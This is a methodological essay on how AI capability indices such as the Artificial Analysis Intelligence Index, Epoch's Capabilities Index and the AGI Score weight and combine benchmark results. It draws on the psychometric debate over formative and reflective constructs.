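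"Science" has changed even more. In v4.1, half of the category was Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of difficult questions, and a quarter was GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA in September because leading systems had saturated it, and v5.0 placed HLE's successor in General. Science now consists of a harder version of CritPt and Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 research tasks from five domains. Those 70 tasks count equally, so a domain's influence depends on its number of tasks. Artificial Analysis also classifies health questions as Science but leaves them out of the index.

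A claim about "scientific" capability that cites this subtotal is based on 110 tasks. With pass rates near one half, the earlier formula gives a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points, so a subtotal of 50 is compatible with values from about 41 to 59. Artificial Analysis runs each task three or five times, which averages out some of the random variation in a system's result on each task but adds no new tasks.

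Because all the weights are fixed, the four categories are only subtotals, and AA-Briefcase contributes 15 percent of the index whichever category it is in. The index therefore makes most sense as a two-level structure of the reflective-formative type, in which tasks reflect the skill that a test measures and the tests form the total. Artificial Analysis describes the index in a way that fits this type, as a "synthesis" across knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

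Three of the nine tests fit the lower level badly, though:

- HLE-Diamond has 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, so it may measure two skills. This is a smaller problem if the two are as hard to tell apart as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* suggests.
- AA-Omniscience uses the same 3,000 questions for two scores, accuracy and the avoidance of hallucinations. A system could hallucinate less by declining to answer, without knowing any more than before.
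- AA-Briefcase combines task success, analytical quality and presentation into one rating. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the first two and did worse on presentation. The rating is itself a composite.

The comparison between Astra and Sol also shows how much a component's actual influence can differ from its nominal weight. Astra scored 53 on v4.3 and Sol scored 47. Hallucination rate is one of the components with the smallest weight, 5 percent, but it contributes the most to this gap because the two systems differ most on it. Sol's rate was 92 percent and Astra's was 51 percent, which adds $41 \times 0.05 = 2.05$ points to the gap. Terminal-Bench has a weight of 10 percent. Astra scored 59.1 percent on it and Sol 39.9 percent, which adds $19.2 \times 0.10 = 1.92$ points. Together,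 these two components have 15 percent of the weight and account for about four of the six points.

AA-Briefcase uses a different unit, an Elo score calculated from head-to-head comparisons between systems, as in chess. To include it in an average of percentages, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. The numbers 500 and 2,000 are choices, and dividing by a smaller number would have given AA-Briefcase more influence at the same nominal weight.

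A new version of an index can change a system's score more than a new generation of systems does. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5 at 63 on v4.1.1. A month later, the same system scored 51 on v4.3 because the tests had become harder. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 53 on v4.3 to 57 in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a November page from when v5 was in force. A reader who compared Opus 5's 63 with Astra's 57 would rank them in the wrong order, because Astra leads by 53 to 51 on v4.3, the version with published scores for both.

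The ranking of systems has been steadier than their scores. On v4.1, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 61, Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. On v4.3 the same systems scored 51, 50 and 47. Small leads are still unreliable. The August update changed only the AI graders for three tests and the version of a fourth, but it raised Muse Spark 1.2's score by 2.7 points, more than Astra's lead over Opus 5.

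### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute, starts from the opposite assumption. Its Capabilities Index uses a method by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which each system has one latent capability and every benchmark score is an effect of it:

$$\mathrm{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of system $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. The slope $\alpha_b$ acts as a loading because it sets how strongly the benchmark score depends on capability. When a system's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent.

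The equation does not determine the scale of $C_m$. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling all of them and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a commonsense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 2.65, GPT-5 should score 50 percent and GPT-4 about 26 percent.

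Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 179 systems and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, or 19 percent of the possible combinations. If all the benchmarks reflect one capability, the gaps only make the estimates less precise. If they don't, a system tested mostly on coding and one tested mostly on images get scores that share a scale but measure different things. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by running all its tests on each system.

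Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't cleanly capture what AI systems can do, and that they use one for simplicity. They found that on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the equation predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. A second dimension that separates coding from work with images would produce this pattern. Ho and colleagues interpret this pattern as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

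Those misses are exceptions. The single capability explains 71 percent of the variation on average among benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent among those with more than 40. This is consistent with the dominant dimension that other researchers have found, and the same doubts about its cause apply.

The index also predicts an outside measure, the time horizon, better than most single benchmarks do. The research organisation METR estimates a system's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the system can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that the index explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of this horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. One benchmark, FrontierMath, reached 97 percent, but with only about ten systems. Both capability and time horizon rise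 with release date, so some of the 85 percent may come from this shared trend.

### How many are reflective-formative

In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) sort 91 subskills into 14 domains and three layers, but they don't combine them into a total score. Planning, for example, builds on memory and attention. They base the layers on human development and on hypotheses about which abilities support which others, and they say that their procedure doesn't validate those dependencies. Their map is a useful list of candidate components. Evaluators may need one because, in the roughly 16,000 papers they classified, nearly every paper on a typical domain covered the same one subskill.

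| Published work | Lower level | Upper level | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Score | Formative | Formative | Type IV | Chosen points combine narrow abilities into domains and domains into the total, and there is no common set of items |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, v5.0.1 | Reflective by design | Formative | Type II, if the tasks in each test measure one skill | Pass rates on sets of similar tasks, combined with chosen weights |
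| Epoch Capabilities Index | Reflective | None | Single-level reflective | Every benchmark is an effect of one latent capability |
| Fang and colleagues' taxonomy | None | None | Not a score | It organises subskills but does not measure or combine them |

So only one of the three totals has a reflective-formative design, and even that depends on an assumption about its tasks. Artificial Analysis could test the assumption using its existing records of which tasks each system passes. For example, if the tasks in FrontierCode correlate more strongly with one another than with the tasks in CritPt, and pairs of them satisfy the equal-products condition from the second section, the lower level of the design holds for those tests. The two Terminal-Bench tests are the most likely to fail, because both require skill with a command line and Terminal-Bench 4.0 also includes science tasks. The company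 would also have to report accuracy and hallucination as separate skills and treat AA-Briefcase as three skills.

The AGI Score needs more work. Hendrycks and colleagues would have to choose a fixed set of tasks for each of the 47 narrow abilities, run them on several dozen systems, and have more than one person grade the answers. The narrow abilities could then serve as reflective subskills and the ten domains as subtotals, as in the Artificial Analysis index. Ten tasks per ability would mean 470 tasks for each system, fewer than AutomationBench-AA alone has. Grading the answers to tasks such as writing a paragraph or holding a natural conversation would be harder than running them.

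To produce a reflective-formative score, Epoch would need to estimate a separate capability for each subskill, such as coding and image understanding, and then combine them with stated weights. There are currently too few scores to do this. The 179 systems have an average of 7.4 scores each, so with three subskills, each system would average only two or three scores per subskill, and many systems would have none for at least one subskill.

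## Who or what should set the weights?

The AGI Score and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index both use weights that their publishers chose, and Artificial Analysis has changed its weights between versions. An evaluator can set weights in four ways: weight every component equally, rely on theory or experts, estimate which weights best predict an outcome, or choose weights to fit the score's intended use. These methods suit different questions, so they can give the same system different totals even when each is applied correctly.

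### Equal weights

Reynolds argues that "Equal weighting isn't neutral", even if it can look like a way to avoid choosing weights, because it amounts to claiming that all the abilities matter equally.

The result also depends on the choice of domains. The theory behind the AGI Score treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues made them separate domains, so long-term memory gets 20 percent of the total. If they had kept it as one of nine domains and averaged the two memory scores, it would get 11 percent. With the same test results and domains still weighted equally, GPT-5 would then score 61.1 instead of 57, and GPT-4 would score 27.8 instead of 27.

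One practical advantage of equal weights is that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results to favour a particular system, although people can still change the list of components. Equal weights also suit the AGI Score's aim of rewarding breadth, but Hendrycks and colleagues say that the score doesn't directly predict automation. Anyone forecasting which jobs AI will take over would need a different argument for weighting hearing as heavily as reasoning.

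### Weights from theory and expert judgement

Reynolds proposes weights based on how central each ability is to intelligence:

$$w_j = \lambda g_j + (1-\lambda) s_j$$

Here $g_j$ comes from ability $j$'s loading on the general factor in human test data, and $s_j$ comes from a judgement about how much other abilities depend on ability $j$. Each is rescaled to sum to 1 across the ten domains. Reynolds varies $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 0.9, so the human data always get more weight than the judgement.

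Reynolds also gives an example set of weights and calls it illustrative, since other teams could defend different numbers. The table applies these weights to the published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, with each domain score shown as a percentage of that domain's maximum. The "change" columns show how many points the total gains or loses compared with weighting every domain at 10.

| Domain | Weight | GPT-5 score | Change for GPT-5 | GPT-4 score | Change for GPT-4 |
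|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 14 | 70 | +2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 13 | 90 | +2.7 | 80 | +2.4 |
| Mathematics | 13 | 100 | +3.0 | 40 | +1.2 |
| Working memory | 12 | 40 | +0.8 | 20 | +0.4 |
| Reading and writing | 12 | 100 | +2.0 | 60 | +1.2 |
| Vision | 8 | 40 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hearing | 8 | 60 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory storage | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory retrieval | 7 | 40 | −1.2 | 40 | −1.2 |
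| Speed | 6 | 30 | −1.2 | 30 | −1.2 |
| Total | 100 | 57 → 63.9 | +6.9 | 27 → 29.8 | +2.8 |

Mathematics, reasoning and knowledge account for most of GPT-5's gain. The new weights move 14 percentage points from the five lower domains in the table to the five upper ones. If each domain counts in proportion to its change in weight, GPT-5 averages 80.7 on the domains that gain weight and 31.4 on those that lose it, so it gains $0.14 \times (80.7 - 31.4) = 6.9$ points. GPT-4's averages are 37 and 17, so it gains only 2.8. It gains nothing from the extra weight on reasoning because it scored zero there.

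Reynolds advises laboratories to publish both totals. A difference of more than 10 points would suggest an uneven profile, and a difference of less than 5 would mean that equal weighting did no harm. GPT-5's difference is between these limits. GPT-4's is below 5 even though it scored zero on four of the ten domains, so a small difference shows only that a system does about as well on the domains that gain weight as on those that lose it, not that its profile is even.

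The illustrative weights also work against one of Reynolds's own arguments. Reynolds objects to equal weighting because a system that can't store new memories can still get a high total, even though it lacks something that general intelligence requires. But under the illustrative weights, a zero on memory storage lowers the total by 7 points instead of 10, and GPT-5's total goes up. This is probably because storage and retrieval share the weight of a single human ability, which leaves each with less than a tenth of the total weight.

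Another problem with using human loadings is that a loading doesn't show how much an ability contributes to a whole. An ability could be a poor indicator of general intelligence in people, perhaps because nearly everyone has enough of it, and still be essential to an AI system. Reynolds concedes that the loadings are only correlational evidence and hopes to add experimental results from AI systems.

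### When new weights can change a ranking

GPT-5 beats GPT-4 under both sets of weights, and it would do so under almost any other. The gap between two systems, $a$ and $b$, is the weighted sum of the gaps on each domain:

$$T_a - T_b = \sum_j w_j (a_j - b_j)$$

If no weight is negative and system $a$ is ahead or level on every domain, no term in the sum can be negative. GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 on seven domains and level on three: memory storage, memory retrieval and speed. GPT-4 therefore can't come out ahead under any such weights. The gap could range from 0, with all the weight on those three domains, to 70 points, with all of it on reasoning. Reynolds's weights increase the gap from 30 points to 34.1.

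Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two systems only if each is ahead on at least one domain. In the running example, system A scores 0.90 on debugging, 0.60 on planning and 0.30 on information search, and system B scores 0.50, 0.60 and 0.85. A is ahead by 0.40 on debugging and B by 0.55 on search, so A has the higher total whenever the weight on debugging is more than $0.55/0.40 = 1.375$ times the weight on search. Someone who disagrees with the evaluator's weights can check whether they would also disagree with the ranking by comparing the ratio of their own two weights with 1.375.

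A system that beats its rival on every domain stays ahead overall when the weights change, but it may fall behind if a domain is added on which the rival does better.

### Weights estimated from an outcome

Estimating weights by regressing an outcome on the subskills still requires judgment, because somebody has to pick the outcome and the weights depend on it.

Methodologists call the resulting problem interpretational confounding. *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* (Guyon, 2018) traces the idea to a 1976 article by Ronald Burt. Burt separated a construct's nominal meaning, what the researcher says it means, from its empirical meaning, what it turns out to mean once the researcher has estimated the model. Interpretational confounding occurs when the two differ.

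*Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* discusses an example from Keith Markus and Denny Borsboom's 2013 book on test validity. Two researchers measure socioeconomic status from the same information, such as income and education. One chooses the weights that best predict life expectancy, and the other chooses those that best predict happiness. There is no reason to expect the two composites to resemble each other, but both researchers will call theirs "socioeconomic status".

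Findings collected in *Studying Socioeconomic Status* (Antonoplis, 2022) suggest how much such composites could differ. In the 2016 US election, people with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump, while people with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton. A researcher who estimated the weights by predicting votes for Trump would therefore probably give education a negative weight, so earning a degree would lower a person's "socioeconomic status".

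Antonoplis describes how the meaning can also drift within a single study. When a model has several outcomes, it estimates the construct from what those outcomes have in common. If a study uses depression and life satisfaction as outcomes, the construct will be whatever part of wellbeing the indicators can predict, even if the researcher wanted to measure people's resources. Similarly, an evaluator who estimated agentic capability from two programming outcomes would get a measure of programming.

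The same thing could happen with two hypothetical AI evaluators that give the same debugging, planning and information-search items to the same systems. One estimates weights to predict how much of a system's paid office work clients accept, and the other to predict how many faulty programs a system repairs. Both publish the result as "agentic capability".

| Outcome | Debugging | Planning | Information search | System A | System B |
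|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid office work | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Software repair | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.68 | 0.61 |

A customer comparing the two publications will find B more agentic in one and A more agentic in the other. The evaluators will also measure progress differently. If developers improve a system's debugging by 0.20, its agentic capability rises by 0.10 according to the software evaluator and by 0.05 according to the office evaluator.

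The two composites would still look similar across a whole leaderboard. If the three subskills have equal spreads and correlate at 0.3, the composites correlate at 0.92 and, for normally distributed scores, rank about 13 percent of pairs of systems in opposite orders. If the subskills correlate at 0.79, the average among Zhu's benchmarks, the composites correlate at 0.98 and order about 6 percent of pairs differently. So the choice of outcome matters most for systems with uneven skills, and two published scores can correlate highly without meaning the same thing.

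Different composites can also get the same name when nobody estimates weights. Antonoplis reviewed 152 psychology articles from 2000 to 2019 and found 147 different ways of measuring socioeconomic status. Most of the articles did not define the term, and very few used a formative statistical method.

### Is the method or the model to blame?

Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007) argued in a *Psychological Methods* debate that interpretational confounding is a flaw of formative measurement itself. They held that a construct with formative indicators doesn't exist apart from the model that contains it, and that researchers can't detect the confounding when it occurs.

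Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, rejects each of these claims. He argues that confounding occurs when a model omits or misplaces an effect and also has too few outcomes for the mistake to show up in the data. If the model is correct, there is no confounding, whether its indicators are reflective or formative.

The two evaluators' weights can illustrate his argument. Suppose the coefficients for debugging, planning and information search are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 when the outcome is office work, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 when it is software repair. Suppose also that agentic capability is a real state, that the three subskills each cause it with a weight of 0.3, and that it affects both outcomes equally. Information search also has a direct effect of 0.3 on office work, and debugging has a direct effect of 0.3 on software repair. Each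 evaluator left out one of these direct effects, so the regression added it to that subskill's weight. If they include both effects in one model, they will find the same equal weights for both outcomes.

In *Is Formative Measurement Really Measurement?* (2007), Howell, Breivik and Wilcox replied that researchers will usually be unable to detect this kind of misspecification in practice, or to distinguish it from interpretational confounding. The same numbers support them. Even if everyone agrees that planning affects the outcomes only through agentic capability, four models reproduce the six coefficients exactly:

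| Weights of debugging, planning, search | Direct effects that the model needs |
|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | Search helps office work; debugging helps software repair |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 | Debugging helps software repair; search harms it |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 | Search helps office work; debugging harms it |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.6 | Debugging harms office work; search harms software repair |

Each model has nine unknowns and the two outcomes supply nine variances and covariances, so no degrees of freedom remain to test its fit. An evaluator might reject the last three because having a skill seldom hurts performance, but that judgement would rest on beliefs about debugging and search rather than on the data.

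A third outcome would help distinguish the models. If its coefficients were equal for all three subskills, the first model would need no further direct effects, and each of the others would need at least one more. Bollen is therefore right that the problem isn't built into formative measurement. But Franke and colleagues show that a formative model can pass the test of proportional effects with one group of outcomes and fail it with another. An AI evaluator would also have to run each new outcome, perhaps a set of week-long projects, on dozens of systems. With the small samples available, Howell and colleagues' account seems closer to what AI evaluators will face.

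Bollen's defence also assumes that a true set of weights exists. That makes sense if the subskills cause a separate state. But if agentic capability simply consists of debugging, planning and information search, as in the running example, there is no separate state for the model to describe correctly or incorrectly. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) would stop using the word "measurement" for models with causal indicators, since causes alone can't single out one latent variable.

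Howell and colleagues recommend reflective measurement for testing theories. But an evaluator who followed that advice would have to claim that the three subskills share a common cause, which might be false.

### Putting the weights in the definition

The marketing scholars Nick Lee and John Cadogan proposed in 2013 that researchers should specify the weights as part of the construct's definition. In their view, income and education don't define socioeconomic status until someone says how much each counts. With Laura Chamberlain, they recommended that researchers first choose the weights and the formula, then use them to calculate a single score, and only then examine how that score relates to other variables.

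Fixing the weights in advance prevents the confounding in the example of the two evaluators, because no outcome can affect the weights. It also makes it harder for an evaluator to overstate how well the score predicts, because the score can turn out to predict poorly. If they instead choose the weights that best predict office work, the score is bound to predict it fairly well in the same data, partly by fitting chance differences between the systems.

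The proposal doesn't specify the weights. Lee and his colleagues allow equal weights, a survey of knowledgeable people, the Delphi method (in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers in between), or a function that represents people's preferences. Two evaluators could still define agentic capability differently, but readers could see the difference.

Diamantopoulos (2013), in *MIMIC Models and Formative Measurement*, objects that a composite with fixed weights isn't testable and that replacing a formative model with one doesn't improve measurement. He is right that data can't refute a definition, but they can show that the defined quantity isn't useful, and usefulness is usually what matters for AI scores. Losing testability also matters less for a construct that consists of its subskills, because it has no true weights for a test to confirm.

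The AGI Score and the Intelligence Index already follow much of this advice, since their weights are fixed and public. But under Lee and Cadogan's proposal, each reweighted version of the Intelligence Index measures a different construct, so the version number is an essential part of the name.

### Weights for a stated use

The philosopher Cristian Larroulet Philippi agrees that the weights depend on the outcome, and argues that they should. In *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* (2026), he compares formed constructs with adaptedness in biology, meaning how well an organism suits its environment. A flying lemur has a membrane for gliding, good night vision and mottled fur that hides it. Nobody can add these traits up directly, but a biologist can weight each one by how well it predicts survival, so that the total estimates the animal's chance of surviving. If the biologist used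 reproduction instead, the weights would probably be different.

Larroulet Philippi suggests treating formed constructs in the social sciences as "tailored aggregates" in the same way. His example is a 2025 index that combines cognitive skills with personality traits such as conscientiousness. Its creators set the weights by judging how well each component predicts important life outcomes. He would have them choose one outcome, such as lifetime income, and estimate the weights from data. The index would then clearly represent the expected income of someone with those skills and traits in a given environment.

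An agentic score for office work could likewise be the predicted share of paid office projects that clients would accept, based on a system's debugging, planning and information search. A customer would know what a score of 0.70 means, and could tell that it was wrong if clients accepted only half of the system's next 200 projects. The evaluator who predicts software repair would be estimating a different quantity and would publish it under another name, so the two results for systems A and B would no longer conflict.

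Even when evaluators can measure the outcome directly, the score is useful, mainly because a battery of short tasks is cheaper and faster than hundreds of paid projects. The evaluator measures the outcome on some systems and uses the weights to predict it for new ones. This works only while the new systems resemble the old ones. If the weights come from systems that worked alone, and developers then release systems that hand their debugging to a specialised tool, the old weight on debugging would lead the evaluator to underestimate what the new systems can do. The evaluator therefore has to keep checking the predictions against fresh projects.

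When there are too few systems for a regression, a stated use can also provide the weights. A company might know that 20 percent of the work it wants to automate is debugging, 20 percent is planning and 60 percent is information search. With those weights, A scores 0.48 and B scores 0.73. This kind of average suits work that divides into separate tasks. Where one weak skill can ruin a project, a formula that lets the weakest subskills limit the total may suit better. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes such a formula, which gives GPT-5 only 24 percent.

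Larroulet Philippi doesn't think his proposal will work for every formed construct. He doubts that it helps with socioeconomic status, because tailoring the measure to any single outcome wouldn't give an interesting summary of a person's social position. He is more hopeful about verbal and mathematical ability, since people already defend those tests by how well they predict graduation. He also accepts that a tailored aggregate isn't a promising candidate for a cause, so it should be used to summarise and predict.

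By this standard, "agentic capability" without further description is more like socioeconomic status than mathematical ability. Office clients and software teams want different things from an agent, and neither has a better claim to define the term. "Scientific capability" has the same problem, because designing a good experiment and finding an error in a proof are different kinds of success. An evaluator can settle the meaning by naming one outcome, but the score then applies only to that outcome, and broader claims about agents or science would need more evidence.

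## Do the objections to combined constructs defeat them?

Some methodologists object to combined constructs however the parts are weighted. They argue that a combined construct can't cause anything, that findings about the total are findings about its parts, that an index distorts regressions, and that a profile (the subskill scores side by side, without a total) would be more informative. Each objection holds for some uses of an AI score but not for others.

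### Can a combined construct cause anything?

Edwards (2011) argues in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* that researchers should abandon formative measurement, though he acknowledges that his earlier work with Bagozzi treated it as potentially viable. He and Bagozzi had already held that a cause must be distinct from its effect, so a part can't cause the whole it belongs to. If agentic capability consists of its subskills, it also isn't something additional that could help a system finish a project. Saying that a system succeeded because of its high agentic capability then means only that some mix of its subskills was good enough.

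He also objects that a combined construct mixes distinct things. He compares it to a survey question that asks for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and help to colleagues. Nobody can tell which of the three a rating refers to, so most survey designers would ask three questions. He argues that averaging the three answers brings the ambiguity back. An agentic score of 0.60 has the same problem, because it could come from system A, which scored 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30, or from a system that scored 0.60 on all three subskills. But the comparison isn't exact, because the single survey question never produces separate answers, while an evaluator who averages three subskill scores still has all three and can publish them.

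*In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) gives the fullest reply to these objections. It examines seven common criticisms and finds three recurring faults in them. Critics confuse indicators that cause a construct with indicators that merely make up a composite, use circular arguments, and blame formative measurement for problems that affect all measurement.

The first of these faults limits how far the reply can defend AI scores. Bollen and Diamantopoulos defend indicators that affect a separate latent variable. Bollen and Bauldry require such indicators to match the definition of a single concept, but they allow a composite to be an arbitrary combination of variables. Agentic capability, as defined in the running example, is a composite, so the defence doesn't cover it. Lee, Cadogan and Chamberlain (2014), in *Material and Efficient Cause Interpretations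 of the Formative Model*, make the same distinction in Aristotle's terms, with constituents as material causes and indicators that affect a separate variable as efficient causes.

The table applies the seven criticisms to a Type II score with weights that its publisher has fixed in advance.

| Criticism | Does it apply to a Type II score with fixed weights? |
|---|---|
| The construct doesn't exist independently of its indicators | Yes, by definition |
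| The indicators are causes, not measures | No. Items measure the subskills, and the subskills are parts of the total |
| Several dimensions in one construct are a liability | Yes, if readers see only the total |
| The model assumes that indicators contain no error | No. The items have error terms, although their noise carries into the total |
| The outcomes in the model change the construct's meaning | No, because no outcome affects the weights |
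| The indicators don't affect outcomes in fixed proportions | Often, when someone uses the total to explain or predict an outcome |
| Researchers should set the weights in advance | The publisher has already done so |

The model Edwards proposes to replace formative measurement looks a lot like a Type II model. Satisfaction with each aspect of a job still shapes overall job satisfaction, but researchers also measure overall satisfaction directly, with items such as "In general, I am satisfied with my job". They can therefore find out how much each aspect influences it.

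To follow this design, an AI evaluator would need a direct measure of agentic capability. They might ask two reviewers to read the records of long projects and rate how well each system pursued its goals overall. But the reviewers might simply add up their impressions of debugging, planning and information search. A regression of the ratings on the subskills would then estimate the weight the reviewers gave each subskill, and would not provide evidence of a separate capability.

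Where the construct is only a combination of its parts, Edwards recommends removing it from the model and examining how the parts jointly relate to other variables. A researcher who still wants one figure for their joint effect can combine their separate effects into a composite, using what the sociologist David Heise called a sheaf coefficient, and compare it with the effect of another variable, such as the price of a system. Bollen and Bauldry note that this is only a convenience, since the researcher can always interpret the separate effects instead.

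Edwards's causal argument therefore holds for composites, but it is an objection only to using an AI score as an explanation. Artificial Analysis describes its Intelligence Index as a synthesis of several tests, which doesn't imply that the index causes anything a system does. The objection applies more strongly to a developer who says that a new model writes better software "because it is more intelligent" and cites the index as evidence.

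### Are claims about the total really claims about its parts?

Cadogan and Lee (2013), in *Improper use of endogenous formative variables*, consider the opposite direction, where something else affects the combined construct. They argue that a study can show an effect on the composite score but not on a latent variable behind it. They also advise researchers to theorize about the individual parts, because theories about the total can be superficial and findings about it ambiguous.

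Suppose an evaluator defines general capability as the plain average of coding, science and factual accuracy, and measures each in standard deviations across systems. A developer tries two training changes, with these invented results:

| | Coding | Science | Factual accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Second change | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

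The two changes have equal totals, but the first makes the system much better at coding and gets more facts wrong, while the second improves everything a little. As with the ranking of systems A and B, different weights could put either change ahead. The first scores higher if coding counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, and the second scores higher if accuracy counts for half instead.

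The total can be just as misleading about what the changes will do for customers. Suppose a system's success at a kind of work depends on its subskills through coefficients $b_j$. For software work, the coefficients are 0.5 for coding and 0.1 each for science and accuracy. For answering customers' questions, they are 0.5 for accuracy and 0.1 each for coding and science. Both changes raise the total by 0.2, but the first improves software work by 0.30 and question answering by only 0.02, while the second improves both by 0.14.

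As in the earlier test with two outcomes, the total carries all the effects of its parts only if they act in fixed proportions. With preset weights, each part's coefficient has to be proportional to its weight:

$$b_j = b\,w_j \quad\text{for every } j, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \sum_j b_j\eta_j = bC$$

With equal weights, this means that the parts must all act equally strongly on the outcome.

VanderWeele describes a health study in which the parts of an index apparently did not act alike. The researchers followed 76,362 nurses and measured social integration by adding up scores for attending religious services, taking part in community groups, having close friends and being married. The most integrated quarter developed coronary heart disease at a rate about 21 percent lower than the least integrated quarter. When the researchers examined each indicator separately, they found a similar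 difference for women who attended services more than once a week, but no evidence of one for the other three indicators. Someone who saw only the index might advise a lonely person to join a sports club to protect their heart, which these data wouldn't support. The link with religious services could also have another explanation, because the nurses chose whether to attend.

Reflective scales can fail in the same way. The five statements in the Satisfaction with Life Scale are supposed to reflect a single attitude. VanderWeele reports evidence that four of them predict mortality, but effectively no evidence that the fifth does ("If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing"). This supports Bollen and Diamantopoulos's complaint that critics present general problems as special faults of formative measurement.

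VanderWeele's causal interpretation of totals comes from a theory of treatments with several versions, where the versions are the different ways people can reach the same score. Applied to AI, the theory describes an imaginary experiment in which a company takes systems with the same price and release date, picks one at random from those with an agentic score of 0.70 and another from those with 0.60, and compares how many projects each finishes. If price and date are the only things that affect both the subskills and the results, a regression on the company's past records estimates the average difference this experiment would find. The estimate would go out of date if the old systems had reached 0.70 mainly through planning and new ones reached it mainly through debugging.

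Using a total as an outcome is easier to justify. VanderWeele thinks it reasonable to average the parts of a scale if its users value those parts equally. Health economists use the EQ-5D questionnaire this way, and Franklin and colleagues describe its score as fully determined by the answers. A treatment that relieves pain can therefore raise the score without affecting any separate thing called quality of life.

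A total also has a statistical advantage when the parts move together. Suppose an evaluator measures each gain with a standard error of 0.12 and the errors are independent. The second training change improves each subskill by 0.2, which is 1.7 standard errors, so none of the three gains reaches the usual threshold for significance. The average has a standard error of 0.07, so the same 0.2 is 2.9 standard errors, well above the threshold. An evaluator who tested only the parts might wrongly conclude that the second change did nothing.

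Cadogan and Lee are therefore right that the total adds nothing to an explanation of what a training change did, if the parts are measured well enough. Their objection is easy to meet for AI scores, because anyone who can calculate a total already has the subskill results.

### Does an index distort regressions?

The third objection concerns what happens when a researcher puts a composite into a statistical model in place of the attribute it is supposed to represent. Millimet and Paloyo (2026), in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, start from a regression with two explanatory variables:

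$$y = \alpha + \beta x^* + \gamma w + \varepsilon$$

The outcome $y$ might be the share of paid projects that a system finishes, $x^*$ its agentic capability, and $w$ the amount of computing power used to train it. The researcher can't observe $x^*$, so they use an index $x$, a weighted sum of observed scores. Millimet and Paloyo assume that the regression would give the right answers if $x^*$ were available, so the index is the only source of error.

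They prove that no weighted sum can guarantee correct estimates of both $\beta$ and $\gamma$, however much data the researcher collects. The proof requires that $x^*$ really affects the outcome and that the observed scores don't completely determine $w$. One set of weights would give the right $\beta$, namely the coefficients of the scores in a regression of $x^*$ on the scores and $w$. But a researcher can't run that regression without observing $x^*$. Even those weights would give the right $\gamma$ only under one of two conditions:

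- $w$ carries no information about $x^*$ beyond what the scores already contain.
- The index's error falls as $x^*$ rises, by exactly enough to cancel the bias. In symbols, the error's covariance with $x^*$ equals minus the error's variance.

Millimet and Paloyo call this a "(near) impossibility" result, because the first condition is unlikely to hold unless $w$ is a randomised treatment, and constructing an index generally doesn't satisfy the second.

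In the earlier worked example, the total of three subskill scores had a reliability of 0.854. Suppose that true agentic capability correlates at 0.7 with training compute and affects project success with a coefficient of 0.6, and that compute has no effect of its own. A regression that uses the noisy total instead of true capability gives a coefficient of only 0.45 for capability and 0.11 for compute. A researcher would wrongly conclude that compute helps systems finish projects in some way that the agentic score misses. The noisy total does not fully account for capability, and part of capability's effect appears in the compute coefficient because capability and compute rise together.

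Badly chosen weights can do more damage than noise does. Millimet and Paloyo show that, with formative indicators, the estimated effect can even have the wrong sign.

They are especially critical of principal component analysis, a popular way of deriving weights from the data. It finds the weighted sum with the most variance, including variance from noise. In their example, two measures reflect the same attribute, with error variances of 0.5 and 4. The best weights for recovering the attribute are about 0.62 and 0.08, but principal component analysis gives 0.26 to the precise measure and 0.97 to the noisy one. Standardising the measures first helps, giving weights equivalent to 0.58 and 0.32, but the noisy measure still gets four times as much weight as it should. An AI index built this way could favour a test with few tasks over a longer one just because its scores are noisier.

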